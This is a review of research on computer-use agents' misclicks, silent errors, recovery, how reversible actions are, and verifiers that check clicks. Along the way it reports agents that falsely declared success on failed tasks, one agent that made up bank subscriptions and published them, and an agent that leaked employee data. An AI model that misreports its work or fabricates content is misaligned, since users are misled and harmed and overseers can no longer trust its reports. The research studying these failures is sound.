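Agents could find some of these errors by opening the finished file or reloading the page, but they often don't. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that took a plausible series of steps and declared success without checking that the program had saved or exported the result. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) reports that ParaGUI, a system in which several agents work in parallel, reported success in 111 of its 125 failed tasks. In one of these tasks, an agent corrected a grounding error but then saved a file that failed the final check.

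### How a slip can become a silent error

Two cases from Hu and colleagues show how the visible effects of a slip can differ. Both involve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model.

In the first, the agent had to write a post on a professional network. It opened the right window and typed a draft of several paragraphs, but the text field was not active, so the draft went into Firefox's quick-find bar, which searches the current page, and the post stayed empty. This was visible on the screen, but the agent typed the text again in the same way, with the same result. An agent that didn't look at the post could have carried on as if the draft were in place.

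In the second case, the agent had to create five events in HooliCalendar, a shared web calendar, and invite other people to them. Instead, it clicked the icon for the desktop's own Calendar program. The click landed where the agent aimed it, and a calendar opened. The agent then created all five events there, and each appeared on the screen as expected, but the shared calendar remained empty and nobody received an invitation.

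After the first click, the agent could have fixed the mistake by closing one window. After it had added five events, it had to redo the work in the right program and delete the local copies. The later screenshots also made the error harder to notice, because each new event looked like progress. The only sign of the error was the program's name or appearance, which the agent had already misjudged once.

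### Does it help to know that something is wrong?

The hint conditions separate noticing an error from locating it. The table shows how often each agent recovered, averaged over all depths.

| Agent | Takeover states | Error awareness without a hint | Recovery without a hint | Recovery when told an error exists | Recovery when told where it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 37.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
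| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 33.1% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 30.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 28.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 19.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 20.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Telling the agents that an error existed raised the number of recoveries from 102 to 145. Telling them where the error was and what type it was raised the number to 226. Awareness alone therefore produced about a third of the total gain. Hu and colleagues conclude that locating the error is the main difficulty in diagnosis, but some of the additional gain may come from knowing the type of error.

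The two hints mostly helped with different kinds of errors. At depth 0, the general warning added 15 recoveries, 13 of them from perception errors. An agent that has misread a date may find the mistake if it has a reason to look again. Giving the location as well added another 23 recoveries, 19 of them from planning errors. No agent recovered from a planning error without a hint, probably because the screen matched the faulty plan.

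Even when GPT 5.5 had the location, it failed in 58% of cases. It might have failed some of these tasks without the error too, because it had already failed each of them three times from a clean start.

An experiment in *CUADebug* supports the view that agents need an accurate diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues let Claude 4.5 Sonnet continue 144 OSWorld runs that it had failed after 50 steps. It finished 12.5% of them without help and 13.9% after trying to diagnose the problem itself. It finished 29.2% when given a human's account of the root cause and the correction. Models that inspected complete recordings of failed runs identified the exact root-cause step in 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the model, the method and the set of runs. Two human annotators working independently agreed on the step in 85.8% of cases.

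### Repairing the symptom instead of the cause

An agent that notices a problem may correct only the part it can see. In one run, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to list the user's recurring bank charges in a memo and then mention them in a public post. At step 4, the bank's website showed seven automatic payments, but the agent opened none of them. It left the site at step 14, invented four subscriptions for the memo at step 32, and published them in the post at step 64.

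Editing the post would have left the false list in the memo. To correct both, the agent would have had to return to the bank, read the seven payments and rewrite the post and the memo. Even then, it could not have undone the original publication.

In 1,539 takeover states, the error had spread from one application to at least one other. Without a hint, the agents went back to the application where the error began in 33% of these cases. No agent recovered without going back. In the other 67%, the agents worked on later outputs and left the cause in place, which Hu and colleagues call "symptom patching".

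That description doesn't fit all of these runs. The awareness rates imply that agents noticed an error in about 550 of the 2,250 states, but roughly 1,030 runs never returned to the original application. So in at least almost half of those runs, the agent had not noticed anything to patch and was carrying on with the task.

A general warning raised the share of agents that went back from 33% to 39%, and giving the exact location raised it to 93%. But only about one in ten of the agents that went back recovered in each condition, so the location hint worked by sending more agents to the right place. Those that failed there may have been unable to repair the original data, or may have repaired it without correcting every later document. Without a hint, agents recovered in 7.0% of cases when the error involved one application and in 2.5% when it involved three or more.

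### What an agent forgets

Some agents lose old screenshots but keep the text they wrote about them. *Qwen-CUA* describes a typical setup in which the software replaces a block of ten old screenshots with a fixed line of text when the history exceeds 20 screenshots. The agent's reasoning and actions from those steps remain.

Removing old screenshots from an agent's history can erase the evidence of a mistake but leave the mistake in the agent's own text. Suppose the agent in the invoice example wrote "I have attached invoice 2041" after clicking 2014. Once the screenshot of the file window is gone, only the false sentence remains. The agent could still open the attachment and check, but nothing in its history would give it a reason to.

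In OS-RecoveryEval, the screenshot of the root-cause step is still available at depth 15, at the edge of memory at depth 20, and gone at depth 25. Without a hint, the agents recovered in 7.8% of cases at depth 0, 2.8% at depth 15, 2.0% at depth 20 and none at depth 25. Hu and colleagues see the final drop as a sign that losing the screenshot matters.

The recovery rates alone are weak evidence for that. The agents recovered in 5 of 247 cases at depth 20 and in none of 180 at depth 25. If the chance of recovery were the same at both depths, all five recoveries would fall at depth 20 about 6% of the time. By depth 25, the agents had also worked on faulty data for five more steps, which could lower the chance of recovery even if their memory were perfect.

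Better evidence comes from how often the agents returned to the application where the error began. Among the three weaker agents, with more than 1,500 runs, this rate fell steadily with depth and then dropped sharply once the screenshot was gone. A more direct test would give some agents the missing screenshot at depth 25 and compare their results with those of agents without it.

Keeping more screenshots in memory does not always help. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports a test in which a small model had to save open web articles as PDFs under their titles. It succeeded in seven of eight attempts with five screenshots in memory, but never with one, eight or fifteen. With eight or fifteen, the model repeated actions in loops, apparently because old screenshots distracted it. The test covered only one task, so the best number of screenshots could be quite different for other tasks.

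Extra images can also make clicks less accurate. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from earlier, similar tasks as examples. The model misread the screen slightly less often, but the share of its failures that involved a missed target rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. An agent given more images might therefore recognise some errors more easily but misclick more often.

The text history matters too. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 55 OSWorld tasks, giving them the current screenshot but no earlier ones. Replacing the full text record of earlier turns with short descriptions of past actions lowered every model's average score, by between 7 and 24 points. But even a full text record can't reveal a wrong invoice number if the agent never wrote that number down.

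### The corrected misclicks are missing

The test cases in OS-RecoveryEval, like those Bu and colleagues built, leave out misclicks that the original agent corrected, even in runs that later failed for another reason.

The rule that an agent must fail a task three times also excludes tasks on which it sometimes succeeded, so a chance misclick that ruined one run out of three would not appear. Such cases seem to have been rare, at least for the strongest agent, GPT 5.5. Its success rate implies about 83 failed runs, if that rate comes from the same runs, and 81 of them were on the 27 tasks that it failed every time. Occasional random misclicks would have spread the failures over more tasks. Some of the failures could still have been caused by a misclick that the agent repeats whenever the same icon appears.

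For the same reasons, the 28% recovery rate for execution errors is not an estimate of the repair probability R. There is also no matching error-free state to compare against, so the effect of the error can't be separated from the difficulty of the task. GraceBench does count quick corrections, and its agents returned to a valid path after most of their deviations, but doing so on a short phone task may be much easier than repairing a misclick in long desktop work.

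## Which misclicks can be undone, and which cannot?

An agent that publishes a false list in a public post can edit the post later, but it can't change what people have already read. Whether a later action can undo a click depends on the software and other people, as well as the agent.

### Classes of effect

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what someone can do about the effects afterwards. The classes were written for text commands that agents send to other software, but the definitions also work for clicks. The examples in the table are invented.

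| Class | Meaning | Example of a misclick |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing changes | Clicking an empty part of the toolbar |
| Restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Attaching the wrong invoice to a draft |
| Compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, leads to a result the user accepts | Sending a customer the wrong delivery date, then a correction |
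| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing the user's own access to a shared folder |
| Irreversible | No action can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a customer another company's invoice |

An agent can exactly restore the state before a misclick only if a full record of that state exists, the agent has the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A misclick that puts the wrong invoice in a draft email meets all three conditions. Once the email is sent, it no longer meets the third, so the misclick can't be fully undone even though the "Sent" folder holds a perfect record.

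Researchers disagree about whether sending a message is irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, treat a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

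The disagreement is about two kinds of harm that clicking the same wrong row can cause. If invoice 2014 is an old invoice to Harbour Books, a second email with the right file solves the problem. If it belongs to another customer, Harbour Books has now seen that customer's prices, which an apology can't undo.

It can also be hard to decide which class an action belongs to. Sufi rated 148 of the software tools in their collection, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft labels, 67 were more severe and six were milder. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. A co-author's review with AI help isn't an independent test, but it suggests that the labels depend heavily on such assumptions.

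Zhai and colleagues prove that when an action conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid its cost if it is compensable, or fully satisfy the user if it is irreversible. This result follows directly from their definitions rather than from evidence about agents. In practice, a better model can misclick less and notice its errors sooner, but moving an effect into a milder class usually requires changing the software. The irreversible share h in the three-state chain therefore depends on the programs an agent uses as well as on its skill.

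### How one click does lasting damage

Until the agent clicks "Submit", the contents of a web form usually exist only in the browser, and the agent can change them freely. The click sends them to a server, which may place an order or notify someone before the agent receives its next screenshot. An agent can submit the form too early by clicking "Submit" when it meant to click a nearby "Add item" or "Save draft" button.

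Confirming a payment works in much the same way, except that a bank or shop may allow cancellation for a while. After the payment settles, the agent usually depends on the recipient to return the money. Zhai and colleagues class settled payments as irreversible, as do Yang and colleagues. A payment may be compensable if a refund is available, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund doesn't by itself show that the user avoided every consequence. The user might have needed the money for another bill in the meantime.

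Clicking "Delete" instead of "Archive" beside it is less drastic but harder to notice, because both remove the message from the inbox and the next screenshot may differ only by a brief notice. The agent can restore the message from the trash, but many mail programs automatically empty the trash after a set period, and then the error can't be undone.

Selecting the wrong row in a list usually does no harm until the agent clicks "Send" or "Share", and that second click can be accurate. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar accident, staged in a mock version of the workplace chat program Slack. An agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in the public "general" channel instead of a private accounting channel. The example starts after the mistake, but clicking the wrong line of the channel list would be enough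 to cause it.

If an agent dragging a file releases the mouse button a few pixels too early, the file may drop into a neighbouring folder and disappear from view. The agent can move it back once it works out where the file went. But if that folder is shared, other people may receive the file, and if the folder already contains a file of the same name, the move may overwrite that one.

An overwrite often becomes permanent in two stages. Typing into the wrong spreadsheet cell first changes only the copy in memory. Saving then replaces the version on disk. Autosave does this without a click, so an agent that never pressed "Save" may still have replaced the user's figures. Bang and colleagues give the example of an agent that organises a directory as asked but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. If the software kept an older copy, restoring it would undo the error.

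Revoking a permission doesn't undo what people or programs did while they had it. An agent can switch a file from "Anyone with the link" back to "Private" with another click, which stops later visitors, but someone may have copied the file already. Likewise, a program that received access to the user's contacts may have read them before the agent revoked that access. Waghmare and Sufi class changes to access and credentials as "hard to recover".

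Even closing a browser tab can lose work, and the close button is small and right beside the area that selects the tab. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by typing drafts into web pages, closing the tab and trying to recover the text. If the page had not saved the draft, opening its address again gave an empty field in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Reopening the closed tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text from a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

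When the page saved every keystroke in the browser's own storage, the full draft came back in every case. Autosave therefore protects a draft from a closed tab, but it can also make an unwanted edit permanent. Clicking the same button was harmless on one page and destroyed the text on another. The researchers controlled the three browsers in different ways, so the difference with Safari may come partly from the set-up.

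Trying to correct a misclick can also cause lasting trouble. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) says that retries can lock an account or trigger a limit on the number of requests. For example, an agent that keeps clicking just outside the password field and pressing "Log in" may lock the user out. The survey also says that a small early misclick can lead to a state from which the agent can't recover, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

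### Clicks that go wrong before they land

A click that matches the agent's screenshot can be wrong by the time the computer carries it out. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. In that time, a banner can load and push a button down the page, or a dialog box can open under the pointer and receive a click meant for something else.

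Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, separated this problem from poor aim using five small tasks in which the screen changes while the model is thinking. In one, the agent has to click a moving balloon. Qwen3.8-27B always hit the balloon when it waited for the agent but always missed when it moved at 8 pixels per second, even though the model's click arrived before the deadline.

Chen and Wang then kept the model's decision and timing the same, but replaced its coordinates with the balloon's latest position just before the click. Success rose from 0% to 100%. They also tested a more familiar situation, in which a banner appeared after two seconds and moved the button the agent wanted. The original click failed in all 100 trials, and the updated click succeeded in all 100. The model had chosen the right target each time, and the original clicks failed only because its view of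 the screen was out of date.

Restarting the model with a new screenshot can cause a misclick. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click always landed on it, but restarting added so much delay that every click missed. Restarting worked in 98 or 99 of 100 trials when the screen changed once and then stayed still. The quick coordinate update avoids the delay, but Chen and Wang wrote it separately for each task, so it isn't yet a general remedy.

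Those tasks guarantee a change at a bad moment. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens in more ordinary work, using 100 OSWorld tasks. Based on changes on the screen, the researchers judged that an unmodified agent took 17.4% of its steps from an outdated view. They then added a small model that monitored the screen continuously and cancelled any pending action whose target it classified as lost. It cancelled only 0.03 actions per task.

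The watcher explains only part of the large gap between those two figures. It also interrupted the agent's reasoning about once every two tasks, which would have prevented some outdated clicks. But with the watcher running, 8.3% of steps still counted as outdated. At roughly 30 steps per task, that is more than two outdated steps per task, compared with 0.03 cancelled actions. Most of the changes were probably in parts of the screen that didn't matter, although the watcher may have missed some that did. Clicks that go wrong in this way therefore seem rare on OSWorld, where the screen mostly stays still.

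They are much more common on pages that update themselves. Su and colleagues also used 49 web tasks with games, carousels and live dashboards. The target had changed in 15.9% of targeted actions without the check before each action, and in 3.6% with it. In one game, the agent chose a cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to issue the click. The watcher cancelled the click, which would have hit an orange swatch.

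These errors may be especially hard to diagnose. The agent's history contains a sensible plan, a screenshot with the button in the expected place and a click at that position. Rereading this history would reveal nothing wrong, so the agent has to find the error from its effects.

### What undo, trash folders, delays and confirmations change

Most editing programs keep a list of recent changes and undo the newest one first. An agent can therefore undo a misclick directly if it reacts at once. If it has made ten good edits since, it has to undo those as well and make them again. Many programs also discard the list when they close.

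Undoing an agent's edit is riskier when other people are also editing. Waghmare and Sufi tested a text file in which an agent's edit was followed by an edit to a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also erased the later edit, in all four variants of the test file. A procedure that compared the saved versions and removed only the agent's change kept the later edit. When both edits affected the same line, that procedure left the file unchanged so that someone could resolve the conflict.

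A stranger failure occurred in Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. The usual command for undoing the latest version worked as designed, but a colleague had added a version after the agent's mistaken one. The command therefore removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. An agent that presses "Undo" in a shared document without checking what it will reverse may run into a similar problem.

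With a trash folder, deleting a file only moves it, so the agent has days or weeks to notice the mistake. The trash normally doesn't protect against an overwrite, because the old version of the file never goes into it.

Delayed sending holds a message for a while before delivering it, so cancelling it during that time restores the earlier state. The length of the delay matters more for an agent than for a person, who may notice the mistake within a second. At Xu's average of 6.51 seconds from screenshot to action, a five-second delay would usually end before the agent could click "Cancel", even if it recognised the error immediately. Many agents also pause after each action before taking the next screenshot. A 30-second delay would leave time for perhaps three or four actions, and the one-minute delay suggested earlier for the mail program would be safer.

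A confirmation dialog gives the agent another screenshot in which to notice a misclick before it takes effect. If the agent clicks "Delete" while aiming for "Archive", the next screenshot shows a prompt to confirm permanent deletion, so the agent can see the mistake and click "Cancel". It loses the message only if it makes a second error and confirms the deletion.

But the second error depends on the first. An agent that has selected the wrong customer expects a payment confirmation dialog, so it will probably click "Yes". The dialog can help only if it names the customer and the agent compares that name with its instructions. Even an unexpected screen doesn't always make an agent stop. The agent that opened the File menu by accident, for example, started searching it for its next command.

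Agents give up some of this protection when they replace clicks with typed commands. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) contrasts the confirmations and undo functions of graphical programs with commands such as "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking. An agent working in a terminal can't misclick, but typing the wrong folder name can do more damage than a wrong click in a file manager.

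### Can agents restore an earlier state?

An agent may be unable to undo an effect even when it can be undone. Bang and colleagues tested this with a method called ReTrace on Linux and Windows desktops. Each agent first completed tasks on its own. Software then replayed the exact actions of each successful run several times, and the researchers kept only the runs that succeeded every time, so that later failures were less likely to be due to chance.

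They picked a point in such a run as the target state, led the agent off course from there, and allowed it at most ten steps to recover. Software then replayed the rest of the original run to check for hidden changes. The recovery counted as successful only if the replay completed the task and the recovered screen matched the original one.

Bang and colleagues compared their method with human judgments. The full test did better than screenshot matching alone in 63% of comparisons and better than the replay alone in 82%, so screenshot matching also contributed a good deal. The full test beat an AI judge, GPT-5.4, in only 54% of comparisons.

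The replay test can reject a restored state over a difference the user would hardly care about, because the recorded clicks go to fixed positions and could miss if a window has moved slightly. It can also accept a state with a hidden change if the remaining actions don't depend on that change. Suppose the agent that deleted Bing from the browser had to restore the state before that click. If it closed the settings page without putting Bing back, and the rest of the task involved only the startup page, the test could fail to detect the deletion.

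When the agents carried on with the task, EvoCUA-32B restored the target state in fewer than 1% of cases on average, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had limited success. Telling the agents to return to the target state and showing them what it looked like raised the restoration rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points. Agents therefore normally leave some of their ability to restore a state unused, although telling them which state to aim for also removes much of the difficulty.

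The gains were largest for general-purpose models and smaller for open models with extra training on computer use. Bang and colleagues suspect that this training, which mostly shows agents moving forward through a task, weakens the models' ability to go back. The comparison can't establish that, since the models also differ in size and in how well they follow unusual instructions.

**An agent can finish a task without restoring an earlier state**, so a restoration rate below 1% doesn't mean that EvoCUA-32B fails after 99% of its errors. If an agent makes column C bold instead of column D, it can make D bold and then correct C, so the spreadsheet ends up right without returning to its earlier state. In ReTrace, an agent that carried on had no reason to return to one particular screen, and could count as failing to restore it even if it found another route to the goal. This is one reason GraceBench,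 which accepts any valid path, found that agents got back on course after most deviations.

Bang and colleagues also tested whether adding a restoration step helped agents finish OSWorld tasks. Success rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. It fell from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B. They conclude that accurate restoration helps and poor restoration does harm. The results fit that conclusion, but with only two runs per condition, most of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs.

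The paper's examples show how a poor restoration can do harm by leading an agent to act as though it were back in the old state when it is only close to it. One agent had to right-align some text. After the restoration, the pointer happened to be over the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. Another agent had to choose a font and scrolled as if the font menu were open, although a terminal window was covering it.

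Restoring the computer perfectly to an earlier state would help more. In a separate experiment, Bang and colleagues took tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and returned the computer to an earlier point without relying on the agent. Continuing from either one step before the error or a randomly chosen earlier step led to more successes than starting over with the same number of attempts. The advantage was greatest when the agent had few attempts.

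Zhai and colleagues found a similar saving when users changed their instructions partway through a task. Going back to just before the first action that conflicted with the new instructions worked about as well as a full restart and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. The tools were simulated and labelled in advance by how reversible their actions were, so the agent didn't have to work out what it could undo.

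Keeping a record of actions while the agent works may be more practical than asking the agent to work out how to restore an earlier state by itself. Yang and colleagues built TaskVM, which logs each completed action, marks it as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and works out the clicks needed to reverse it. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two ordinary agents using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, restored it in 0 of 3 and 0 of 5 trials, but they had no restore function. The trials are too few to give a reliable rate. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long as the simpler of the two ordinary agents.

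### Repair when the old state is out of reach

An agent can't undo a disclosure, so it has to choose among imperfect remedies. Li and colleagues study this choice in BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that begin after an agent has done harm, such as exposing personal data or running malicious code. In the Slack case, an agent deleted the message, checked that only the accounting team still had access to the spreadsheet, posted it in the right channel and told the people concerned what had happened. These steps limit the damage, but colleagues may already have read the data.

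Li and colleagues therefore asked people which of two repairs they preferred. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ten plans for each case and used a small model, trained on earlier human choices, to pick one. They estimate that people would prefer the resulting repair to the plain agent's 67% of the time.

In a related set of 1,130 comparisons between written plans, people tended to favour quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. They often disagreed about the same pair, with an agreement score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of these harms may have no single best repair.

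The preference scores don't measure how much harm remained after the repair. BackBench also begins after the harm has been detected, so it doesn't test detection, which agents often fail at. Real agents would probably do worse, especially after a wrong selection that leaves the screen looking plausible.

### What share of misclicks is irreversible?

The main studies of recovery can't provide this figure because their designs exclude many of the relevant clicks. GraceBench kept its agents away from payments and account changes, and AndroidFlux included only errors its researchers judged recoverable. ReTrace needs runs that software can repeat with the same result, which would tend to rule out tasks that send something to a live service. Testers also usually reset the computer between runs, so a deleted file or a wrong setting does no lasting harm.

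Waghmare and Sufi's collection of 536 software tools includes 203 that change something, and their draft labels mark 115 of those, or 57%, as irreversible. This figure counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and doesn't cover misclicks. The irreversible share of misclicks could be far lower, because a stray click often lands on blank space or opens a menu.

The share of misclicks that cannot be undone could be higher in real use than in tests. *OpenGCUA* (2026) points out that test environments typically provide a prepared starting state on a machine reserved for the agent. A user's computer has old files, open tabs and logged-in accounts. A click that misses a window may hit an empty desktop in a test but an open conversation on a user's computer.

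To directly estimate the share of misclicks that cannot be undone, researchers could give agents realistic copies of such computers, with mail and payment services that record every message and transfer without sending any. After each misclick, they could pause the run and have a skilled person try to restore the earlier state. They would also have to count wrong selections that become irreversible only when the agent clicks "Send" several steps later.

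Reports of harm by agents would be a poor way to tell which misclicks can be undone, because many of them involve no misclick. Examples include the leaked access key in *OSWorld 2.0* and the unapproved offer in *CoworkerBench*.

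## How much does checking each click raise reliability?

If an agent doesn't reliably notice its own misclicks, a developer can add a verifier, a model or rule that judges each click. Checking before the computer carries out the click lowers the misclick rate q, and checking after the next screenshot arrives raises the repair probability R, because the agent learns of more errors while they are still easy to undo.

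Only a check before the click can prevent an irreversible change. Suppose an agent misclicks on 5% of steps and one in ten misclicks is irreversible. Over 50 steps, it has a 22% chance of doing irreversible damage at least once, and even a perfect check after each click would not change that. Lowering the misclick rate to 1.6% would reduce the chance to 8%. A confirmation dialog is an exception, since it allows a check after the click but before the change takes effect.

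### How a check before the click changes the odds

Suppose the agent proposes the right click with probability p. The verifier rejects a wrong click with probability s and a right one with probability a. After each rejection, the agent proposes a new click, independently of the last, until the verifier accepts one.

A proposal is both right and accepted with probability p(1 − a), and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − s). The loop always ends in one of these two ways, so the click that the computer carries out is right with probability:

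p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

The result is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of a right click divided by the probability of a wrong one:

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − a) / (1 − s)]

With p = 0.95, s = 0.7 and a = 0.05, the odds start at 19 to 1. The verifier multiplies them by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2, which gives 60 to 1 and a reliability of about 0.984. Without repair, the chance of completing 50 steps successfully rises from 8% to 44%. If the agent also repairs 80% of its misclicks, that chance rises from 59% to 85%, according to the formula for effective per-step reliability. The agent needs only 1.09 proposals per click on average.

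False rejections do little harm in this scheme, because the agent then proposes another click. Any verifier that rejects wrong clicks more often than right ones (s > a) improves the odds that an accepted click is right. A verifier that rejected 70% of wrong clicks and half of right ones would multiply those odds by 1.7, although the agent would need about two proposals per accepted click.

### When the model repeats its mistake

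All of this gain depends on the new proposals being independent. If the model picks the same wrong position every time, it will propose the same click again after a rejection. The verifier will either accept that click eventually, if its verdicts vary, or reject it until the agent gives up. The step fails either way, so reliability stays at 0.95. The check could still prevent harm by stopping the agent before an irreversible click, but it would not help the agent finish the task.

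*GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models repeat their mistakes across attempts. InternVL3-8B, a small open model, hit 71.6% of the targets in ScreenSpot, a test of pointing at elements in still screenshots. If its attempts were independent, it would hit 98% of the targets at least once in three tries, but it hit only 77.9%.

Telling the model about its mistakes helped even less. The researchers used the test's answer key to find the wrong clicks, showed the model each one and asked it to try again. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 73.8%, so the model corrected only 8% of its errors. A model with extra training on graphical interfaces corrected 6%.

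These results greatly reduce the verifier's benefit in the example. If each new proposal after a wrong first one has only an 8% chance of being right, the same verifier raises reliability per step from 0.95 to 0.958, and success over 50 steps from 8% to 11% instead of to 44%. Newer models may vary their attempts more, but some agents in live work also repeat similar errors, such as clicking beside the right button again and again.

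### Does the gain come from zooming or from checking?

Most methods for correcting aim show the model its own click. *Chain-of-Ground* (2025) marks the first predicted position on the screenshot and has the model refine it over further passes. *LookAgain* (2026) shows the model a close-up with a red circle at the chosen point, and the model either confirms the position or moves it. The close-up alone makes small targets easier to read, so an improvement doesn't show that the check helped.

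*AdaGround* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to separate the two effects. The method zooms in on the screenshot in two ways, which gives two candidate clicks. If they differ, it circles each candidate in red on a separate enlarged image and asks the model whether the circle is on the element in the instruction. It keeps the candidate with the higher probability of "Yes". If that probability is below 0.99, it crosses out the position on the full screenshot, tells the model that the click was wrong and asks again.

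The table shows results on ScreenSpot-Pro, where half of the targets are at most 24 pixels on their shorter side. The same Qwen3-VL model proposes and checks the clicks.

| Method | Smaller model (8B) | Larger model (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole screenshot, no zoom | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Fixed zoom, no check | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Two zooms, with a check to choose between them | 65.6% | 75.6% |
| The same, with a retry after rejection | 66.2% | 76.0% |
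| At least one of the two zooms is right | 68.9% | 78.8% |

Zooming accounts for most of the gain. The check adds about two points, and the retry adds about half a point. The verifier has some skill. Based on the scores, when exactly one of the two candidates was right, it chose that one about 78% of the time with the smaller model and 72% with the larger. Always choosing the better zoom's candidate would have been right in 63% and 57% of those cases, respectively.

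The results on larger targets matter more for current agents. On ScreenSpot-v2, the two models hit 92.1% and 94.7% of targets on their own, close to the example's p = 0.95. With s = 0.7 and a = 0.05, the formula gives 97.4% and 98.3% after checking. With AdaGround, the models scored 91.9% and 95.4%. At least one of the smaller model's two zooms was right in only 94.0% of cases, so even a perfect choice between them would have scored well below the predicted 97.4%.

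An agent may also look for a button that isn't on the screen. AdaGround has a separate check that can make the model decline to click in such cases. It caught 15 of 54 with the smaller model and 8 with the larger, while wrongly declining fewer than 1% of the other instructions. In the formula, a is very low, but s is only 0.28 for the smaller model and 0.15 for the larger.

On OSWorld-G, another pointing test, the full procedure took the smaller model about 13 calls and 13.3 seconds per click, compared with one call and 0.9 seconds without the procedure. Wang and colleagues caution that their results do not extend to tasks in which pointing is one step of a longer episode.

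### Using confidence to decide

An agent can save time by checking only the clicks it is unsure about. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) has the model predict the target's position eight times and zooms in only when the predictions are unreliable. This improves accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points on ScreenSpot-Pro but by at most 4.2 on ScreenSpot-v2, again because the larger targets in ScreenSpot-v2 leave less room for improvement.

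*SafeGround* (2026) uses the same kind of disagreement to decide which clicks to accept. The user sets a maximum share of wrong clicks, and a calibration procedure converts that limit into an uncertainty threshold. A stronger model takes over when a click's uncertainty exceeds the threshold. This partly avoids the problem of repetition, since a different model may not make the same mistake.

The limit applies to accepted clicks on average, so clicks on small or unusual buttons could still be wrong more often. Even with a tolerated error rate of 2%, the chance that 50 accepted clicks are all correct is only 36%. If a model misreads an icon the same way every time, its eight predictions will match and the wrong click will look certain.

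### Judging the choice as well as the aim

A verifier that checks only whether a click landed on its intended target would approve a click on "Reply all" when the task called for "Reply". The verifier must compare the click with the task to catch this error.

*Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes GUI-Critic-R1, a critic model that gives the agent feedback on each action before it takes effect, partly to prevent irreversible deletions and payments. *OS-Oracle* (2025) trains a similar critic, which takes the task, the history, the current screen and a proposed action as input and outputs "Yes" or "No". It evaluates each action separately because a critic that only compares two actions has to rank one higher even when both are useless.

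A critic can be accurate overall and still catch few errors. Bu and colleagues used a critic of the same kind as GUI-Critic-R1 to select training data, and it agreed with human annotators 88.7% of the time. But s and a can't be worked out from that rate. If 5% of clicks were wrong, a critic that approved every click would agree with the annotators 95% of the time without preventing any of the wrong clicks.

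The errors a critic trains on also matter. *GAIA* (2026) criticizes developers for often creating these errors artificially, for example by choosing random click positions. A random position is usually much easier to reject than the button next to the right one. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses 12 kinds of errors that are more realistic, including imprecise coordinates and accurate clicks on the wrong element, such as "Sign Up" instead of "Log In".

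A more serious problem is that a verifier may be prone to the same errors as the agent. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) examined 65 steps that its critic misjudged. In 41.5% of them, the critic lacked knowledge of how the application worked and accepted a wrong menu or setting as the right one. In another 23.1%, it misread the screen, for instance by judging that a click had registered when it had not. An agent that lacks the same knowledge would make the errors that this critic approves.

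Shared blind spots also make the remaining errors harder to repair. Suppose half of an agent's misclicks are obvious misses, which the verifier rejects 90% of the time, and half are plausible wrong choices, which it rejects 20% of the time. Plausible wrong choices then make up 89% of the misclicks that get past the verifier. If the agent later repairs 91% of the obvious misses and 17% of the plausible wrong choices, as in the earlier example of visible and silent misclicks, its overall R falls from 0.54 without the verifier to 0.25 with it.

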